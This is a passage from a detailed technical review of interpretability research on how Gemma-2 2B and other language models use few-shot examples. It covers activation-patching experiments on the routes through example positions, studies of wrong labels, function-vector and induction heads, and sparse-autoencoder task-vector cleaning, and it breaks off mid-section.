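| Other valid pairs | Panama–Panama City | The rule and both types |
| Other countries | Panama–Tbilisi | Both types |
| Other capitals | Georgia–Zagreb | Both types |
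| Random words for the countries | where–Tbilisi | The output type |
| Random words for the capitals | Georgia–beeswings | The input type |
| Random words throughout | amide–jerl | The layout |

Suppose the researchers want to know whether the edges from the capitals to t_4 carry the rule. They patch these edges as before, but take the keys and values from the prompt with other countries instead of the random-word prompt. The capitals are the same words in both runs, so the keys and values differ only in what the capitals' positions have gathered from other tokens. If the model now gets Germany wrong, the edges must have carried something about how each capital relates to its country.

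If accuracy stays the same, the information may still be there, but the rest of the circuit doesn't need it.

The prompt with other capitals may be a milder test than it sounds. In the printed example, Zagreb replaces Tbilisi, but Chisinau and Dodoma are still paired with their own countries. Each replacement must have as many tokens as the original, so a random draw from a small dataset may sometimes return the original capital.

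### From the examples to the last separator

Accuracy stayed intact when the replacements came from other valid pairs, so the last separator doesn't use the particular words in the examples. Bakalova and colleagues also took the information for the edges between examples from one valid prompt and the information for the edges into the last separator from another. Accuracy again stayed intact, so the words don't have to agree across routes.

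Wrong pairings had a much larger effect. On Copying, Capitalization, Country-Capital and Present-Past, the model failed even though the inputs and outputs still had the right types. On these tasks, the edges from the outputs to the last separator carry the rule.

Person-Sport was the exception, as the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy when athletes were paired with the wrong sports. Even when random words replaced the athletes, it often gave the right sport, or at least some sport. When random words replaced the sports, it tended to copy a word from the prompt or produce something unrelated. On this task, the model mainly needs the examples to show that the outputs are sports.

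The types may already suggest the rule, since the obvious sport to name after an athlete is the one they play, although the obvious capital to name after a country is also its own, and Country-Capital failed the same test. The number of possible outputs may also matter. There are far fewer popular sports than capitals, so a randomly chosen sport is more often right. With five equally likely sports, a prompt with ten random pairings would contain two correct ones on average. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

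### When do wrong labels do no harm?

Bakalova and colleagues connect the Person-Sport result with a well-known puzzle. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that models given 16 examples with randomly chosen labels performed only 0–5 points worse than with correct labels. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets.

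Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3–16 points in most settings, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5–16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The models apparently needed to see the kind of input, the kind of output and the format, but hardly needed correct pairs. Gemma-2 2B shows the same pattern on Person-Sport, where patching also traces the pattern to the edges from the outputs to the last separator.

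With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tested labels that were always wrong. In three of the four cases they report, examples with wrong labels still gave 92–100% of the benefit of correctly labeled ones. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10 points. Two of the three robust cases involved MetaICL, a model with extra training on learning from examples. That training seems to have made it rely on the format.

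Some of the models also had little to lose. On many of the classification datasets, several of them did no better than guessing even with correct labels. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, examined this in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX on 17 datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line to accuracy at different shares of correct labels:

accuracy = β_0 + β_1 × (share of correct labels)

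The slope β_1 measures how much accuracy depends on the labels being correct. It averaged 0.309 in their own set-up, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The steepest slope was for a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones. Slopes below 0.1 occurred mostly on datasets that the models classified poorly regardless of the labels.

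An average over many datasets can therefore suggest that labels generally have little effect, even if they affect most of the individual tasks. The contrast between Person-Sport and the other four tasks in Gemma is more consistent with this variation across tasks than with the original claim.

Labels can also be wrong in a consistent way. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, swapped the labels throughout the prompt, so that positive reviews had the label "NEG" and negative ones "POS". Averaged over eight datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with eight correct examples and 52.8% with eight swapped ones. (The headline measure in this study is the share of predictions that match both the true label and the swapped one. It is always zero because the two labels always differ, so only the accuracies are informative.)

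Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn to reverse the meaning of a label. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, a 2025 comparison of transformers with other architectures, counted swapped labels as correct and found that examples with swapped labels improved the score of every model tested, including models with little more than a billion parameters. The two results are compatible because examples can have a large effect without making a model apply the reversed rule reliably. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the swapped labels about 10% of the time without examples and 53% of the time with eight.

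Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the examples had balanced labels. When the labels were a mix of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

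Liu interprets this as retrieval from the set of labels in the prompt. The models may not be making a mistake, since "always answer cat" is a sensible rule after eight such examples, and nothing in the nonsense prompts suggests "dog". But the result shows how strongly the example outputs limit a model's answers. For Country-Capital, Gemma needs something more general than a list of earlier outputs, because "Berlin" is not among them.

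The type of the output and the rule may also depend on different attention heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for these heads in models with 3 to 34 billion parameters in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025). Following Pan and colleagues, they distinguished task recognition (identifying the possible labels) from task learning (working out which input gets which label). A head scores high on recognition if its output points towards the labels as a group, and high on learning if it favours the correct label over the others. Largely different heads scored high on each measure. Induction heads resembled the recognition heads much more than the learning heads, as expected of heads that promote whatever labels they attend to.

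### Does the model look for similar examples?

An attention head could use the examples selectively. Germany is more like Moldova than like Tanzania, so a head at t_4 might read mostly from Chisinau. The classical account of induction heads, extended to approximate matches, predicts something like this.

Bakalova and colleagues tested the idea by changing where a head attends while keeping the information at each position fixed. They replaced either the keys or the queries with those from another valid prompt for the same task and left the values unchanged. For instance, given a query from a prompt about Kenya, a head that attends more to similar countries should shift its attention to Dodoma, Tanzania's capital.

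| | Country-Capital | Present-Past | Copying | Capitalization | Person-Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 80% | 94% | 96% | 97% | 87% |
| Keys swapped | 81% | 94% | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| Queries swapped | 81% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 87% |

These results are for ten examples. With three, the largest drop on any task was 3 points, which is within sampling error. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the heads do not favour examples that resemble the query.

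The swaps support a slightly weaker conclusion. Every example in these prompts demonstrates the same rule, and the last separator doesn't use the individual words. Moving attention from Chisinau to Dodoma would therefore barely change the answer, even if the heads did prefer similar countries. The experiment shows that such a preference is not necessary for these tasks. To find out whether it exists, one would have to compare the attention weights themselves. (In text classification, where the examples have different labels, the choice of example could decide the answer.)

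Bakalova and colleagues caution that the heads could still find the outputs as an induction head would, by looking for tokens that follow an earlier tab. Swapping keys or queries between valid prompts doesn't test this, because the prompts all have tabs in the same places.

### What the examples pass to one another

The edges between outputs, such as Chisinau → Tbilisi, mainly carry the output type. On Country-Capital, accuracy fell significantly only when random words, rather than wrong capitals, replaced the correct capitals.

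On the capitalization task with three examples, the circuit normally scores 89%. Accuracy fell to 81% when the edges between outputs carried information from capitalized words that did not match their inputs. It fell to 56% when they carried information from random words without capitals, as low as when the researchers corrupted these edges completely. Most of the benefit of these edges therefore comes from the information that the outputs are capitalized.

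Bakalova and colleagues take the remaining loss as a sign that these edges also carry the rule, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gap between 89% and 81% is about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, though a comparison on the same prompts could be more precise. With ten examples, only the output type mattered.

The edges between inputs, such as Moldova → Georgia, substantially affected only the Country-Capital task. There too, accuracy fell when random words replaced the countries but not when other countries did. The information can reach the answer through the query or through the outputs of later examples, and Bakalova and colleagues patched each route separately.

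| Edges patched | Replacement for earlier countries | 3 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79% | 80% |
| Query to last separator | Random words | 58% | 73% |
| Query to last separator | Other countries | 80% | 80% |
| Outputs to last separator | Random words | 70% | 65% |
| Outputs to last separator | Other countries | 78% | 77% |

Both routes matter. The query seems to benefit more with three examples and the outputs more with ten, but the difference is uncertain because each score is based on 100 prompts.

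This might help because some country names are ambiguous. In the running prompt, "Georgia" could also mean the US state, whose capital is Atlanta. If the Georgia position contains the information that Moldova is a country, the model can identify the right Georgia before it reaches Tbilisi. The same information would help with a query such as "Jordan" or "Chad", which could be a person's name. This would also explain why the word "Moldova" itself is unimportant, since any other country would resolve the ambiguity equally well. Bakalova and colleagues did not test ambiguous names separately.

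### Errors when information is missing

Wrong answers are further clues to what each patch removed. Bakalova and colleagues sorted the model's answers into five groups: the right answer, a repetition of the query, another word of the right output type, a word from the corrupted prompt, and anything else. Most of the errors they could interpret fell into the middle three groups, which they call fallback tasks.

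Fully corrupting the edges from the outputs to the last separator often made the model repeat the query or copy another word from the prompt. In the running example, it might answer "Germany" or "nothosaurus". The separators still indicate that the prompt is a list with a repeated structure, which may be enough to trigger copying.

When the corrupted prompt kept the output type but broke the input-output pairing, the model usually produced another word of the right type, such as the wrong capital for Country-Capital. Copying has no distinctive output type because any word can be an output, and on that task the model often reproduced words from the corrupted prompt.

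Corrupting the edges between examples also made the model copy more. This happened on Capitalization when the edges between outputs lost the output type, and on Country-Capital when the edges between inputs lost the input type. The type information these edges carry therefore helps keep the model from copying, even though the edges into the last separator remain open.

The errors are consistent with the layout alone leading to copying, the output type narrowing the answer to the right kind of word, and the rule selecting the correct word. Some of the copied words may have a simpler explanation, since the answer "nothosaurus" could come directly from the patch.

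### When most examples are ambiguous

On an ordinary Present-Past prompt, the model can learn the rule from any single example. Bakalova and colleagues made a harder version with verbs whose present and past forms are the same, such as "put" and "spread". The pair put–put fits both the Present-Past rule and Copying. They collected 20 such verbs and placed some at random positions in each prompt.

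Only the Present-Past rule fits all the examples in such a prompt, because a pair like give–gave rules out copying. But adding up the evidence could wrongly favour copying, for example if seven examples point towards copying, three point towards the past tense, and each contributes equally.

The table shows accuracy with ten examples. The neighbour circuit is the parallel circuit plus edges between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs.

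| Ambiguous examples | Full model | Earlier separators cut off | Neighbour circuit | Parallel circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% | 93% | 80% |
| 7 | 95% | 85% | 68% | 56% |

The full model's performance barely drops, while the parallel circuit's drops by 37 points. The edges between neighbours recover 12 of those points. The earlier separators, which matter little on ordinary prompts, make a 10-point difference here. Bakalova and colleagues reached 89.9% after adding several kinds of edges through the separators and allowing each output to pass information to all later outputs. This larger circuit is less informative about the route, but it shows that the parallel circuit fails here because the examples cannot affect one another.

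Most of the wrong answers were copies of the query. Bakalova and colleagues expected this because the ambiguous examples are consistent with Copying. But the model also often copies the query when it has no information about the task, so these errors don't show whether the last separator received the wrong rule or no clear rule.

The links between examples could resolve the ambiguity in two ways. Ambiguous examples might receive information from the clear ones, so that the position of the second "put" encodes the past tense instead of copying. Or clear examples might receive information from the ambiguous ones, so that the position of "gave" carries a stronger or different signal that overrides the evidence for copying. The model could also do both.

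To compare these, the researchers patched the edges that run to the last separator from either the seven ambiguous examples or the three clear ones. They took the replacement activations from prompts with only one kind of example, which removed any influence of the other kind.

| Examples patched | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| Ambiguous | Only ambiguous examples | 90% |
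| Ambiguous | Only clear examples | 94% |
| Clear | Only ambiguous examples | 2% |
| Clear | Only clear examples | 46% |

The evidence against the idea that ambiguous examples take on the right rule is strong. Depriving them of all contact with clear examples did no harm, so the model doesn't need them to change. Nor can they do the job alone. When activations from ambiguous verbs replaced the three clear examples, the seven others still had whatever they had received from the original clear ones, yet accuracy was 2%. (The patch also adds three more votes for copying, which might drown out a weak signal from the other seven.)

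The main evidence for the alternative is the 46% accuracy when the clear examples came from a prompt with no ambiguous ones. If three clear examples of the past tense were enough for the last separator, accuracy should have stayed near 90%. The 44-point fall is far too large to be sampling error, so the surrounding examples must affect what the clear ones contribute.

It is less certain how this happens, because the patch replaces both keys and values. Contact with ambiguous examples might change the keys, so that the last separator attends more to "gave", or the values, so that "gave" carries a stronger signal. Bakalova and colleagues say that the altered representations override misleading information, which would fit either mechanism. Swapping only the keys or only the values would distinguish the two. A useful control would be to take the clear examples from another prompt with the same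 mixture. If accuracy then stayed near 90%, combining activations from different prompts could not explain the fall to 46%.

Their explanation also implies that order should matter, because an ambiguous example can affect only the clear examples that come after it. If all three clear examples came first, the ambiguous ones could not affect them, and the model should do worse unless the separators compensate.

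### When one example is wrong

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which one example contradicts the others, rather than being ambiguous but correct. They tested two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and two Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion). In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14". In the other, it has to work out what invented words mean. Without examples, the models did about as well as guessing.

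Making a single example follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell with eight examples, seven of them correct, and the size of the drop varied with the position of the wrong example. When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the wrong example's rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. An arbitrary choice between the two possible wrong operators would give about 50%, so the models seem to pick up the wrong example's rule rather than just lose track of the correct one.

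Jiao and colleagues then looked for signs of both rules inside the models. Linear probes detected the wrong rule in early and middle layers. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because the researchers had trained the probes to detect whether a rule appeared at least once in the examples. Predictions decoded from the later layers are more informative. In the results they show in detail, a single wrong example lowered the highest probability of the correct operator from 0.62 to 0.52 and raised that of the wrong one from zero to 0.30.

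They also identified two groups of attention heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to a particular example and change their output a lot when it is wrong. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, shift their support from the correct rule to the wrong one. Removing five to ten heads of either kind raised accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to 11%, while removing random heads lowered it. These are relative improvements, so an 11% gain would take a model from 60% to about 67%. The smaller Llama and Qwen models improved the most, while Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%.

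Jiao and colleagues instructed their models to think step by step and let them write up to 2,048 tokens before answering, whereas Bakalova and colleagues had Gemma answer immediately. Jiao and colleagues measured the heads at the end of the prompt, so some of the computation that decides the answer may happen later, while the model writes its reasoning.

In both studies, a minority of the examples can outweigh the majority. Three clear verbs outweigh seven ambiguous ones in Gemma, and one wrong sum can outweigh seven correct ones in the other models. Perhaps an example gains influence when it differs from those before it, which would help the model when the earlier examples are ambiguous and hurt it when the differing example is wrong. To test this, one could adapt the verb experiment by replacing the wrong example's activations with activations from a prompt in which every example follows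 the same wrong rule. If the wrong example then lost influence, as the clear verbs did, its contrast with the earlier examples would be part of the reason it misleads the model.

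## Which attention heads of Gemma-2 2B form the routes?

The edge from Chisinau to the last separator combines 208 attention heads, and most of them probably contribute little to the answer. To find the ones that matter, Bakalova and colleagues pruned each position-level circuit, first by head and then by edge. They checked which of the remaining heads were function-vector heads. Five heads in layers 12 to 15 ranked in the top ten on all five tasks, and four of them consistently read from the example outputs.

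### From positions to heads

The pruning treats each head at each position as a separate unit, so a head can stay in the circuit at t_4 and drop out at y_2. The running prompt has nine relevant positions: four countries, three capitals, the last tab and the answer, which may take several tokens. With 208 heads at each position, there are 1,872 units.

1. For each unit, estimate how much the loss would change if its output came from the random-word prompt. The score is the average over prompts of |(z − z′) · ∇L|, where z and z′ are the clean and corrupted outputs. This is the attribution estimate without its sign.
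2. Replace the outputs of the lowest-scoring 20% of units with their corrupted values.
3. Score the remaining units again in the reduced model, and replace the lowest 20% of those.
4. Repeat until the loss has more than doubled or accuracy has dropped by more than 10%, compared with the position-level circuit. Keep the last version within both limits.

Ten rounds would leave about 200 of the 1,872 units. A single ranking could discard two heads that back each other up. Rescoring can prevent this, because once one head is removed, the other's score can rise enough to keep it in the circuit. Because the score ignores the sign, the circuit can also keep heads that work against the right answer.

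The next stage prunes connections inside the remaining heads. An edge now specifies a layer, a head, and the positions that the head reads from and writes to. Bakalova and colleagues scored these edges with edge attribution patching and stopped pruning when the loss reached 1.5 times its value before this stage or accuracy fell to 90% of its value before this stage. They didn't prune edges from the whole model at once because they expected that to produce less regular patterns between positions.

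The thresholds came from preliminary experiments and were not tuned extensively. If both stages lost as much accuracy as allowed, the final circuit would keep only 81% of the position-level circuit's accuracy. On Country-Capital with three examples, accuracy would drop from 79% to 64%, while the full model gets 90%. A head missing from the final circuit may therefore still contribute to accuracy.

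All the head-level circuits come from prompts with three examples. The links between examples mattered more with three examples than with ten on some tasks, and less on others, so the heads could also differ in longer prompts.

### Which layers do what?

In the pruned circuits, contextualization happens in the lower half of the network, while most of the edges that bring information from the examples to t_4 are in the middle and upper layers. The architecture partly forces this order, because information that has moved from one position to another can only move again in a later layer. But it doesn't require most of the contextualization to happen in the lower half.

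The two steps also overlap, so "contextualize, then aggregate" describes a general tendency rather than a strict order. On Country-Capital, head 4 in layer 13 moves information from y_2 to y_3 and also from all three capitals to t_4. In layer 15, head 7 still moves information from the last example's country to the query, which heads in layers 16 and 17 can then carry to t_4. On Copying, one head in layer 6 already moves information from an example output to t_4.

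### The heads that recur

Bakalova and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each task by function-vector score, which measures how much a head's output from valid prompts restores the right answer on prompts with shuffled labels. The table lists every head that ranked in the top ten on at least two tasks. L14H0 means head 0 in layer 14. A head "reads example outputs" if at least one edge from an output to t_4 survived the pruning.

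| Head | In the top ten on | Reads example outputs on |
|---|---|---|
| L12H1 | All five tasks | All five |
| L13H4 | All five tasks | All five |
| L14H0 | All five tasks | All five |
| L14H1 | All five tasks | All five |
| L15H3 | All five tasks | Country-Capital |
| L17H7 | All except Present-Past | Country-Capital |
| L15H0 | Capitalization, Present-Past, Copying | All three |
| L16H6 | Country-Capital, Capitalization, Copying | Country-Capital |
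| L15H7 | Country-Capital, Person-Sport | Both |
| L17H3 | Capitalization, Copying | Neither |

Another 11 heads appear on one list each, so 21 different heads fill the 50 places. Two lists of ten heads chosen at random would share about half a head on average, but any two of these lists share at least five. Copying and Capitalization share nine, perhaps partly because both tasks draw their English words from the same source.

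Adler and colleagues independently computed function-vector scores for Gemma-2 2B on six tasks: antonyms, capitals, past tenses, translation into French, languages of countries, and currencies of countries. L14H0 ranked first on all six, and the other heads that recurred included L12H1, L13H4, L14H1 and L15H3. These are the same five heads, although four of the six tasks were new.

The match also shows that both papers number their layers from 0. Adler and colleagues do so, since they list a head in layer 25 of a 26-layer model. Bakalova and colleagues say their layers and heads start from 1, but their lists include a head 0. If their layers did start from 1, their L14H0 would be L13H0 in the other paper, and the agreement on all five heads would be an unlikely coincidence.

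### Where the heads read from

In 38 of the 50 entries, at least one edge from an example output to t_4 survived, which supports the idea that function-vector heads collect information about the task from the examples. L12H1 also passes information from y_2 to y_3 on three tasks, so the same head can link examples at one position and combine them at another.

L14H0 and L14H1 are not fully independent, because they share one set of keys and values.

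By contrast, L15H3's only surviving edge on Capitalization, Present-Past and Copying runs from t_4 to itself. Through this edge, the head can only use information that earlier layers have already brought to t_4, the last separator. Bakalova and colleagues suggest that such edges process or forward information about the task. Perhaps L14H0 collects the rule from the examples and L15H3 turns it into a form that later layers can use, though the MLPs between the two heads could also make this change. A high function-vector score doesn't show that a head reads the examples itself, because the score only measures the effect of what the head writes at t_4.

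The lists also suggest that later examples matter more. An edge to t_4 survives from the third output in 37 entries, from the second in 31 and from the first in 19. On Person-Sport, L14H0 is the only top-ten head that reads the first output. This could be because later outputs already contain information from earlier ones, or because the heads just attend more to recent tokens.

Differences between tasks are harder to interpret. L12H1 has ten surviving edges on Country-Capital and three on Capitalization. It may do more on Country-Capital, or the pruning may have stopped earlier there because accuracy fell sooner. Earlier stopping could also explain why L15H3, L16H6 and L17H7 read example outputs only on Country-Capital.

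On Copying, L17H7 is in the top ten by function-vector score but has no edges left after pruning. The score measures whether a head's output can repair a prompt with shuffled labels, while pruning estimates whether the circuit depends on the head when the prompt is correct.

The heads that link the examples in the lowest layers don't appear in these lists, because the score only covers outputs at t_4. L20H6, L23H0 and L23H5 are late heads that appear only in the Present-Past list. Two of them, L20H6 and L23H5, also appear in Jacopin's (2026) study of rhyming, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* Jacopin suppressed Gemma-2 2B's internal features for one rhyme, activated a feature for another, and measured how much each of the 208 heads changed its attention to the last prompt token. L21H5 changed the most, followed by L20H6, and L23H5 was also among the heads involved. The rhyming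 prompts contained no input-output pairs, and a change in a head's attention doesn't show that the head affects the answer. The overlap is therefore at most a hint that these heads help to produce a chosen word in different tasks.

### Is the strongest induction head also a function-vector head?

L15H0 is the clearest case of overlap between the two kinds of head. Adler and colleagues surveyed all 208 heads on two million tokens of web text. They predicted each head's average output from how much it usually attends to each type of token, then ranked the heads by how far they departed from this prediction, and L15H0 came third. In a separate test on repeated random tokens, it put 94% of its attention on the token that induction would predict, more than any other head in the model. It is also in the function-vector top ten on Capitalization, Present-Past and Copying, and on each it reads all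 three example outputs from t_4.

The overlap is real, since the numbering agrees, and it fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that the two scores were correlated in other models. The top ten of 208 heads is about 5%, a looser cutoff than the 2% they used to compare the two groups. But the recurring heads do not typically have high induction scores. For example, L14H1 is in the top ten on every task but scores only 0.05.

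The overlap does not show that L15H0 helps *by* induction, because the head could find the example outputs by induction and then write information about the task instead of promoting the words it attends to.

An induction head might even get a high function-vector score without carrying information about the task. On a prompt with shuffled labels, the head promotes the words that appear as outputs, none of which is the right answer. The function-vector test replaces the head's output with its average over valid prompts, which promotes any particular word much less. The right answer could become more likely just because the head promotes the wrong ones less. Inserting the head's average output from a different task could test this. If that helped just as much, the improvement would not depend on information about the original task.

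A high induction score also doesn't show that the model depends on the head, even for repeating sequences. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-Neo models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain from seeing a block of random tokens again. Other heads therefore always preserved some of the ability. To find out how much few-shot learning in Gemma-2 2B depends on L15H0, researchers would have to remove that head and measure accuracy on the three tasks.

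L17H3 is a less obvious overlap. It has an induction score of 0.37 and is in the top ten on Copying and Capitalization, but none of its edges from the example outputs survive on either task. It reads the query and the last separator instead. The answer is the query in Copying and the query with a capital letter in Capitalization, so the head may help to copy the query, though no one has tested this.

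### A different score picks different heads

Adler and colleagues also ranked the heads with another method, which needs no shuffled prompts and only one run of the model per prompt. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last token of the few-shot prompts, subtracted the output that the head's usual behaviour would predict, and chose the ten heads with the largest difference.

The new lists shared only two or three of their ten heads with the function-vector lists. Most heads in the new lists were in layers 6 to 9, while the function-vector heads were in layers 12 to 15. To compare the lists, the researchers built a function vector from each set of ten heads and added it to prompts without examples. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly.

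| Task | Heads chosen by function-vector score | Heads chosen by difference from usual output |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 91% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 96% |
| Antonyms | 57% | 79% |
| Languages | 27% | 40% |
| Currencies | 7% | 0% |
| French translation | 0% | 38% |

Each figure comes from 120 trials. Some of the gaps depend on how the researchers inserted the vectors. When they added each head's output at its own layer, accuracy on past tenses was 80% for the function-vector heads and 97% for the others. On capitals, the accuracies were 90% and 20%, respectively.

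The function-vector ranking therefore misses heads whose outputs can make the model perform a task. The model may not normally rely on those heads, because inserting a vector can make it perform the task even if it usually uses another route. The same caution applies to function-vector heads, but the surviving edges in the pruned circuits are separate evidence that the model uses them.

Adler and colleagues suggest one reason the function-vector score can be unreliable. The score measures recovery from shuffled labels, so there is less to recover when the model can guess the answer from the query alone. On shuffled prompts, Gemma-2 2B gave the right answer a probability of 0.35 for antonyms and 0.04 for French translation. The ranking was noisier on tasks whose answers were easier to guess.

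The cut-off at ten heads is also arbitrary. In the larger models that Opiełka and colleagues studied, most heads had function-vector scores near zero and only a few had a measurable effect. If Gemma-2 2B is similar, the last few heads in a top ten may have very little effect. Heads that recur across tasks and in both studies are much safer to interpret than those that appear on a single list.

Even a reliable function-vector ranking can miss heads that a task needs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses path patching to trace few-shot circuits for addition problems whose answers are all one too high. Its main model is Gemma-2 9B, but it also names the heads for Llama-2 7B. In Llama-2 7B, the top ten function-vector heads are in layers 9 to 16, and none of them is in the circuit. Nearly all of the circuit's heads are in layers 27 to 31.

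## Can the circuit be described in sparse features?

The circuits so far show which positions and heads carry information about the task to the last separator, but not how the model encodes it. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream whose individual numbers have no clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders rewrite such vectors as sums of a few learned directions, called features, which are often easier to interpret. Kharlapenko and colleagues used them to describe a circuit for in-context learning in Gemma-1 2B, which has 18 layers to Gemma-2 2B's 26. They repeated some of their experiments on Gemma-2 2B, but did not trace the circuit there.

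### Rewriting a vector as a few features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the likely reason that a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder therefore has many more features than the vector has numbers, but lets only a few of them be active at once. For an activation x it computes

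z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function f sets negative values to zero, and some versions also set values below a threshold to zero. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of z at zero, usually with a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty).

Suppose that before f is applied, three features at the last separator have the values 0.2, −1.1 and 6, and that the threshold is 1. Only the third remains active, so the reconstruction is 6 d_3 + b_dec, where d_3 is the third column of W_dec. Researchers interpret the feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most.

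Kharlapenko and colleagues used two sizes of Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, or roughly 7 and 28 times the 2,304 dimensions of the residual stream. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the standard Gemma Scope autoencoders have about 100 features active at a time.

A transcoder uses the same equations, but x is the input of an MLP and x̂ approximates the MLP's output. This makes it more useful for tracing circuits. An autoencoder shows which features are present after an MLP, whereas a transcoder also gives an approximate account of how the MLP produced them. If feature u writes in the direction d_u and a later feature v reads in the direction e_v, then the direct contribution of u to v at the same position is

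contribution = z_u (e_v · d_u)

apart from normalisation. The first factor depends on the prompt and the second only on the weights, a separation that *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes as the key innovation of transcoders.

A transcoder's approximation of an MLP layer can be rough. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that, with the same number of active features, transcoders harmed Gemma-2 2B's predictions more than autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs did. The paper suggests several possible causes, including Gemma 2's newer type of MLP and errors in the implementation.

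### Cleaning a task vector

Kharlapenko and colleagues began with task vectors, which serve the same purpose as the function vectors described earlier. They computed each task vector by averaging the whole residual stream at the separators of many few-shot prompts, rather than adding up the outputs of selected heads. Their prompts separate input from output with an arrow, as in "hot → cold", where the running prompt uses a tab. They studied 23 tasks, including countries and capitals, past tenses, translation and picking an item from a list.

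Simply feeding a task vector to the autoencoder worked poorly. In Gemma-1 2B, this gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction was noticeably less effective than the original vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute this partly to the averaging, which produces a vector unlike any single activation in the autoencoder's training data. They therefore developed a method called task vector cleaning:

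1. Use the autoencoder's decomposition of the task vector as a starting point. This gives a list of weights θ, one for each feature.
2. Build a new vector from these weights and add it to the residual stream at the arrow of zero-shot prompts, such as "Germany →".
3. Compute a loss that combines the model's error on the right answer with an L1 penalty on the weights:

   L(θ) = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖_1

4. Adjust θ to reduce this loss, and repeat until the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 steps.

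Here L_NLL is the negative log-probability of the right answer, ‖θ‖_1 is the sum of the absolute weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.01, a feature with a weight of 5 adds 0.05 to the loss. Removing that feature lowers the total loss if it raises L_NLL by less than 0.05.

The method removed 50–80% of the active features in Gemma-1 2B, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3, while largely preserving the vectors' effect. The researchers adjusted the weights on 24 input-output pairs and tested the result on another 24, so the success doesn't come from memorising the first set.

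The cleaned vectors often worked better than the originals. Cleaning selects features that help the model perform the task and can change their strengths freely, so the surviving features are not necessarily the ones that made the original vector work.

In Gemma-2 2B, task vectors worked best at layer 16. This fits the head-level results, because the five function-vector heads that recurred across tasks are in layers 12 to 15 and would have written their output to the residual stream by layer 16.

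### Features that trigger a task

Many of the surviving features were active in ordinary text just before the word that completed an example of the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. For example, the antonym feature was active on "and" in "hot and cold".

To test whether one such feature could trigger a task, the researchers added it at the arrow token of zero-shot prompts in Gemma-1 2B and measured the change in loss. Most features helped with only one task. The main exception was translation, where several tasks shared a general feature and a separate feature seemed to represent the language. The main chart exaggerates the pattern a little because the researchers rescaled the effects, set small ones to zero and left out features that had little effect on any task. But only a few features per task had a strong effect in the unfiltered results too.

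Subtracting the features from ordinary few-shot prompts had less specific effects. It often lowered accuracy on other tasks too, and subtracting features unrelated to any particular task also lowered accuracy substantially. Kharlapenko and colleagues took this as a reason not to rely on such interventions alone.

In Gemma-2 2B, single features from Gemma Scope also triggered tasks in zero-shot prompts, and they were about as specific as in Gemma-1 2B. However, no single strength worked best for all of them. The researchers tried several strengths between 30 and 300 for each feature and kept the one that helped most on any task. This selection favours large effects, so the experiment is better evidence that Gemma-2 2B has such features than of how large their effects normally are.

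### Searching for the rest of the circuit

Task-execution features explain what happens at the arrow, but not what activates them. To find out, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted sparse feature circuits, a method Marks and colleagues had developed on much smaller models. For each of Gemma-1 2B's 18 layers, Kharlapenko's team trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, another on the attention output, and a transcoder on the MLP.

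A node in their circuit is a feature at a type of token. The types are the instruction at the start of the prompt, inputs, arrows, outputs, newlines and everything else. (If a word has several tokens, only the last one counts as an input or output.) The score of feature i at tokens of type T is

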